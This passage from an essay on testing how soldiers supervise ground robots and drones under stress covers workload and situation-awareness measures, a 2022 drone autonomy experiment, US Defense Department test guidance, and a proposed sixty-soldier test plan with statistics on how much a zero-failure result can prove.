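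Live exercises combine many of these pressures, along with bad weather, rough ground and an opposing force that can adapt. On 2 June 2022, Belgian soldiers fought a mock battle for a village while five small ground robots brought them ammunition. *Human-Agent Teaming Between Soldiers and Unmanned Ground Systems in a Resupply Scenario* (De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robots met all the technical requirements. But it includes no measurements of the soldiers' stress or workload, so it provides little evidence of how well the interface would work under pressure. Live exercises are also expensive to repeat, and no two runs are quite alike.

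### Ethical limits

Researchers may make soldiers uncomfortable, but they must not put them in real danger. They should submit the plan to an independent ethics board and set limits beforehand for noise, heat, lost sleep and exertion. A medic should be able to end any session. Chen and colleagues explained the risks to their volunteers, obtained written consent and checked them for simulator sickness at the end, although their experiment was much milder than a test under stress would be.

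Consent is harder to obtain in an army because soldiers may not feel free to refuse when their sergeant asks for volunteers. Someone outside the chain of command should recruit them, and they must be able to stop at any time without harming their careers. If researchers deceive people, as in the fake dive, they should keep the risk small and tell them the truth afterwards.

The survival-school study suggests a way to learn about stronger stress without creating more of it. Its trainees were going through the interrogations anyway, and the study only added a memory test. An army could add a few robot requests to hard training that soldiers already do, as long as this does not make the training less safe.

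### Measuring how operators cope

The review by Bray-Miners and colleagues found that researchers most often measure situation awareness, workload and performance on the task.

For workload, the usual tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a session, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. They then compare these six factors in pairs and choose which contributed more to their workload. Each factor's weight is the number of times they chose it, out of 15 comparisons:

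workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Suppose someone rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 50, performance at 40 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted ratings add up to 1,000, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 67 out of 100. Chen and colleagues note that people tend to give higher ratings on a computer than on paper, so testers should use the same version throughout. The six factors don't include fear, so a test also needs a separate stress questionnaire.

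The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and question the operator. Good questions for operators of robots that ask for help would be "Which robots are waiting for an answer?", "Which is in most danger?" and "What will Robot 3 do if you don't reply?" Chen and colleagues used a similar method, giving people 12 seconds to answer each question before the mission resumed.

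The students had significantly better situation awareness and reported less workload when the robot drove itself than when they steered it by joystick. The share of targets they identified at checkpoints did not differ significantly, so a test that only counted targets would have missed the advantage of letting the robot drive. The method has drawbacks, since each pause gives a stressed operator a short rest, and nobody can pause a live exercise.

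Performance on a second task shows how much attention the operator has left. Spotting enemies near the operator is a more realistic second task than pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and it matters in its own right. If an operator answers every request but stops noticing enemies, the interface takes too much attention.

Heart rate and similar signals can show a reaction while it is happening. Chen and colleagues attached three electrodes to each student, recorded ten minutes of quiet rest for comparison, and estimated arousal from variations in the time between heartbeats. But a racing heart may come from fear, hard thinking or climbing a hill, so these signals are most useful when people do the same physical work in both conditions being compared.

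The most direct measures are how long operators take to answer requests and how many they leave unanswered or answer wrongly. Testers need to report these together, because response time alone can make performance look better than it was. An operator who answers seven requests in 8 seconds each and ignores three still has an average response time of 8 seconds. Prewett and colleagues also warn that researchers who don't measure response times to alerts may not notice when one task interferes with another.

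### The 2022 drone experiment

An experiment published in 2022 shows that people's ratings can favor the wrong design. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had 41 people each supervise four simulated drones on five-minute missions. The drones photographed soldiers along four routes, and a person or a machine had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, people chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy.

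Each participant tried four arrangements for labelling targets. In the manual arrangement, people chose every label themselves. With advice, the drone suggested a label, but people had to select one. With consent, the drone filled in the label, and people confirmed or changed it. With veto, the drone labelled the target by itself, and people could correct it afterwards. About 92 percent of the drones' labels were right.

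| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto did significantly better than the other two on the first three measures and did not differ significantly from each other. Veto had the lowest workload score, so an army choosing by that score would have picked it. But with veto, people left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed.

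The result partly conflicts with the earlier Army simulation, in which robots that acted unless overruled did best. One task involved driving near pedestrians and the other labelling photographs. The choice between consent and veto should therefore depend on which errors matter most in the task, though it remains unacceptable for a robot to fire weapons unless overruled.

Rebensky and colleagues measured distress with a questionnaire but did not try to cause it. Distress and workload fell together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Before the analysis, the researchers removed six people whose trust ratings or behaviour were far from the average. Removing outliers is common, but a test for combat should keep them, because an army needs to know if one soldier in eight reacts very differently from the rest.

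### Team metrics and US test guidance

Good mission results can also hide weaknesses, as Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. They divide measures into capability (what the team can do), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what they achieve).

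Suppose the tunnel robot asks about the debris, gets no answer, drives over it and returns with its photographs. The robot performed well, but the interaction failed, and the next heap may trap it. A test that recorded only completed missions would count this as a success. Wojton and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the person, the machine and the team, objectively where possible. Their framework helps testers choose what to measure, but the briefing includes no test of whether it predicts which teams will fail in combat.

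US test policy separates developmental testing, which finds problems while engineers can still fix them, from operational testing, which checks whether the system works for its users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for real operators to carry out complete missions in a controlled setting during developmental testing. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) replaced the older document's rules on operational testing.

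A companion document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers have to evaluate response time, whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. But it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it appears to exclude the CSIRO robot, which used reinforcement learning to learn when to ask, and robots that plan with a language model. Their requests are among those that most need testing, because engineers can't easily predict when these robots will ask.

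The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the most relevant advice. It recommends testing both whether an autonomous system detects anomalies and alerts the person overseeing it, and whether that person responds effectively. It also tells testers to account for stress, workload and fatigue, and to simulate network failures to see whether the fallbacks work.

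The guidebook is not binding, and it says the department's measures of human-machine teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also says these test methods assume fairly predictable human responses, an assumption that may fail in stressful environments. Each programme must therefore still decide how to create stress, how many soldiers to test and what counts as a pass.

### A test plan for sixty soldiers

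In one possible test, sixty soldiers each supervise five simulated robots while watching for nearby enemies. Each soldier does this on one calm day and one stressful day, and half start with the stressful day. On the calm day they are rested and work in a quiet room. On the stressful day they have slept badly, sprint with a pack before each session and hear recorded gunfire. The tasks are the same on both days, so any difference in the results mainly shows the effect of stress.

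Each day has three 15-minute sessions in varying order: one with no requests for help, one with three and one with twelve. The session without requests shows how many enemies the soldiers spot when no robot interrupts them. In the other two sessions, one robot also gets stuck without asking for help, to test whether the soldier notices.

Testing calm and stressed soldiers with both few and many requests can reveal a problem that neither change causes alone. These results are invented:

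| Requests answered in time | Three requests | Twelve requests |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 98% | 94% |
| Stressed | 95% | 75% |

Raising the number of requests to twelve lowers the share answered in time by 4 points when soldiers are calm, and stress lowers it by 3 points when requests are few. If the two effects added up, stressed soldiers with twelve requests would answer 91 percent in time. They answer 75 percent, so the combination lowers the share by another 16 points. Engineers who tested many requests only on calm soldiers, and few requests only on stressed ones, would have approved the design.

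Two further trials follow on the stressful day. In the first, all five robots ask within ten seconds, as they might when they reach the same obstacle, and one of them is carrying a casualty. In the second, the radio link fails just after a robot sends an approval request, and the link comes back after the request has expired. Testers check that the robot uses its fallback, that the soldier realises the robot is out of contact, and that a late approval has no effect. These trials fit the advice in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, to push systems to at least the limits of their expected missions.

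The testers should keep measuring after each disturbance ends, because a soldier who clears all five requests but answers slowly for the next ten minutes has not recovered. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method that tracks people and machines before, during and after a disturbance, and calls it promising but in need of validation.

The army should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. The pass marks below are examples, and all apply to the stressful day.

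| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Routine requests answered in time | At least 90% with three requests and with twelve |
| Wrong answers | At most 5 percentage points more than on the calm day |
| Robots stuck without asking | Soldiers notice at least 80% within three minutes |
| Enemies spotted | At most 10% fewer than in the session without requests |
| Five requests at once | At least 57 of 60 soldiers help the casualty's robot first |
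| Lost link | Every robot uses its fallback, and no late approval takes effect |
| One urgent request per soldier | All 60 soldiers answer in time |

If pass marks are not set before a test, people can choose whichever result suits them. In the 2022 drone experiment, supporters of veto could cite its low workload, supporters of consent could cite its correct labels, and supporters of advice could cite the fact that nobody chose a wrong route.

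The testers should also check that the stressful day was stressful, by comparing distress scores and heart rates during the sessions on both days. If soldiers felt equally calm on both days, a pass would show only that the interface works for calm people.

### What sixty answers can prove

Suppose all 60 soldiers answer their urgent request in time. The true share of unanswered requests could still be about 5 percent. If each soldier has the same chance p of failing to answer, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

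(1 − p)⁶⁰

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.049, so the testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 4.9 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials quickly approximates this limit, giving 5 percent here.

A rate of 5 percent may be too high. In the earlier queue calculation, an operator with ten robots received about 50 requests an hour, so two or three would go unanswered every hour at that rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the army would need 299 trials without a failure. If one of the 60 soldiers failed to answer, the upper limit on the rate would rise from 4.9 to about 7.7 percent.

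The plan uses 60 soldiers and counts one urgent request from each, so that the requests are independent. Giving ten requests each to six soldiers would save money and also make 60 requests, but a soldier who notices the first one will probably notice the others too. In the extreme case, where each soldier answers either all ten or none, the test would have only six independent trials, and the true share of soldiers who fail to answer could be as high as 39 percent.

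The limit also applies only to soldiers and conditions like those in the test. Sixty good results from experienced scouts after a sprint are much weaker evidence of how new recruits would perform after three nights without sleep.

### The gap between the laboratory and combat

One objection to laboratory tests is that they cannot reproduce combat, where soldiers may be wounded or see their friends die. De Cubber and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between field trials and real operations, although they mean mainly the terrain and weather that robots face. The gap must be wider for the operator's fear. RAND's warning that human-machine teams will need more than civilian parallels applies here, since a student who fears a small shock is a poor model for a soldier under artillery fire.

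The objection is right that passing the test doesn't prove an interface is ready. An interface that works for an operator after a sprint and some recorded gunfire may still fail in battle.

An army learns more from a failed test. If soldiers who are merely tired and out of breath can't find the request from the casualty's robot, they probably won't find it under fire either. There can be exceptions, since volunteers may care less about a simulated casualty than a real one, and artificial noise may annoy them in ways that real noise would not. These are reasons to investigate a failure, but dismissing it would be reckless.

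Finding such a failure early also saves money. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says that testing human-machine teaming during development is critical to avoiding costly rework. Moving a request from the corner of the screen to the centre may take an engineer an afternoon before the army buys the system, but afterwards it might mean retraining thousands of soldiers. An army can start with cheap tests at a desk, drop the designs that fail, test the rest under stress in a laboratory, and take only those that pass to a live exercise.

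Testing should continue once soldiers use the robots on operations. The interface can record when each request arrived, when the operator opened it and what they answered, without interrupting anyone. If soldiers answered almost every request in the test but leave 20 percent unanswered in the field, the army will know the test was too easy, and the records may show which requests caused the trouble.
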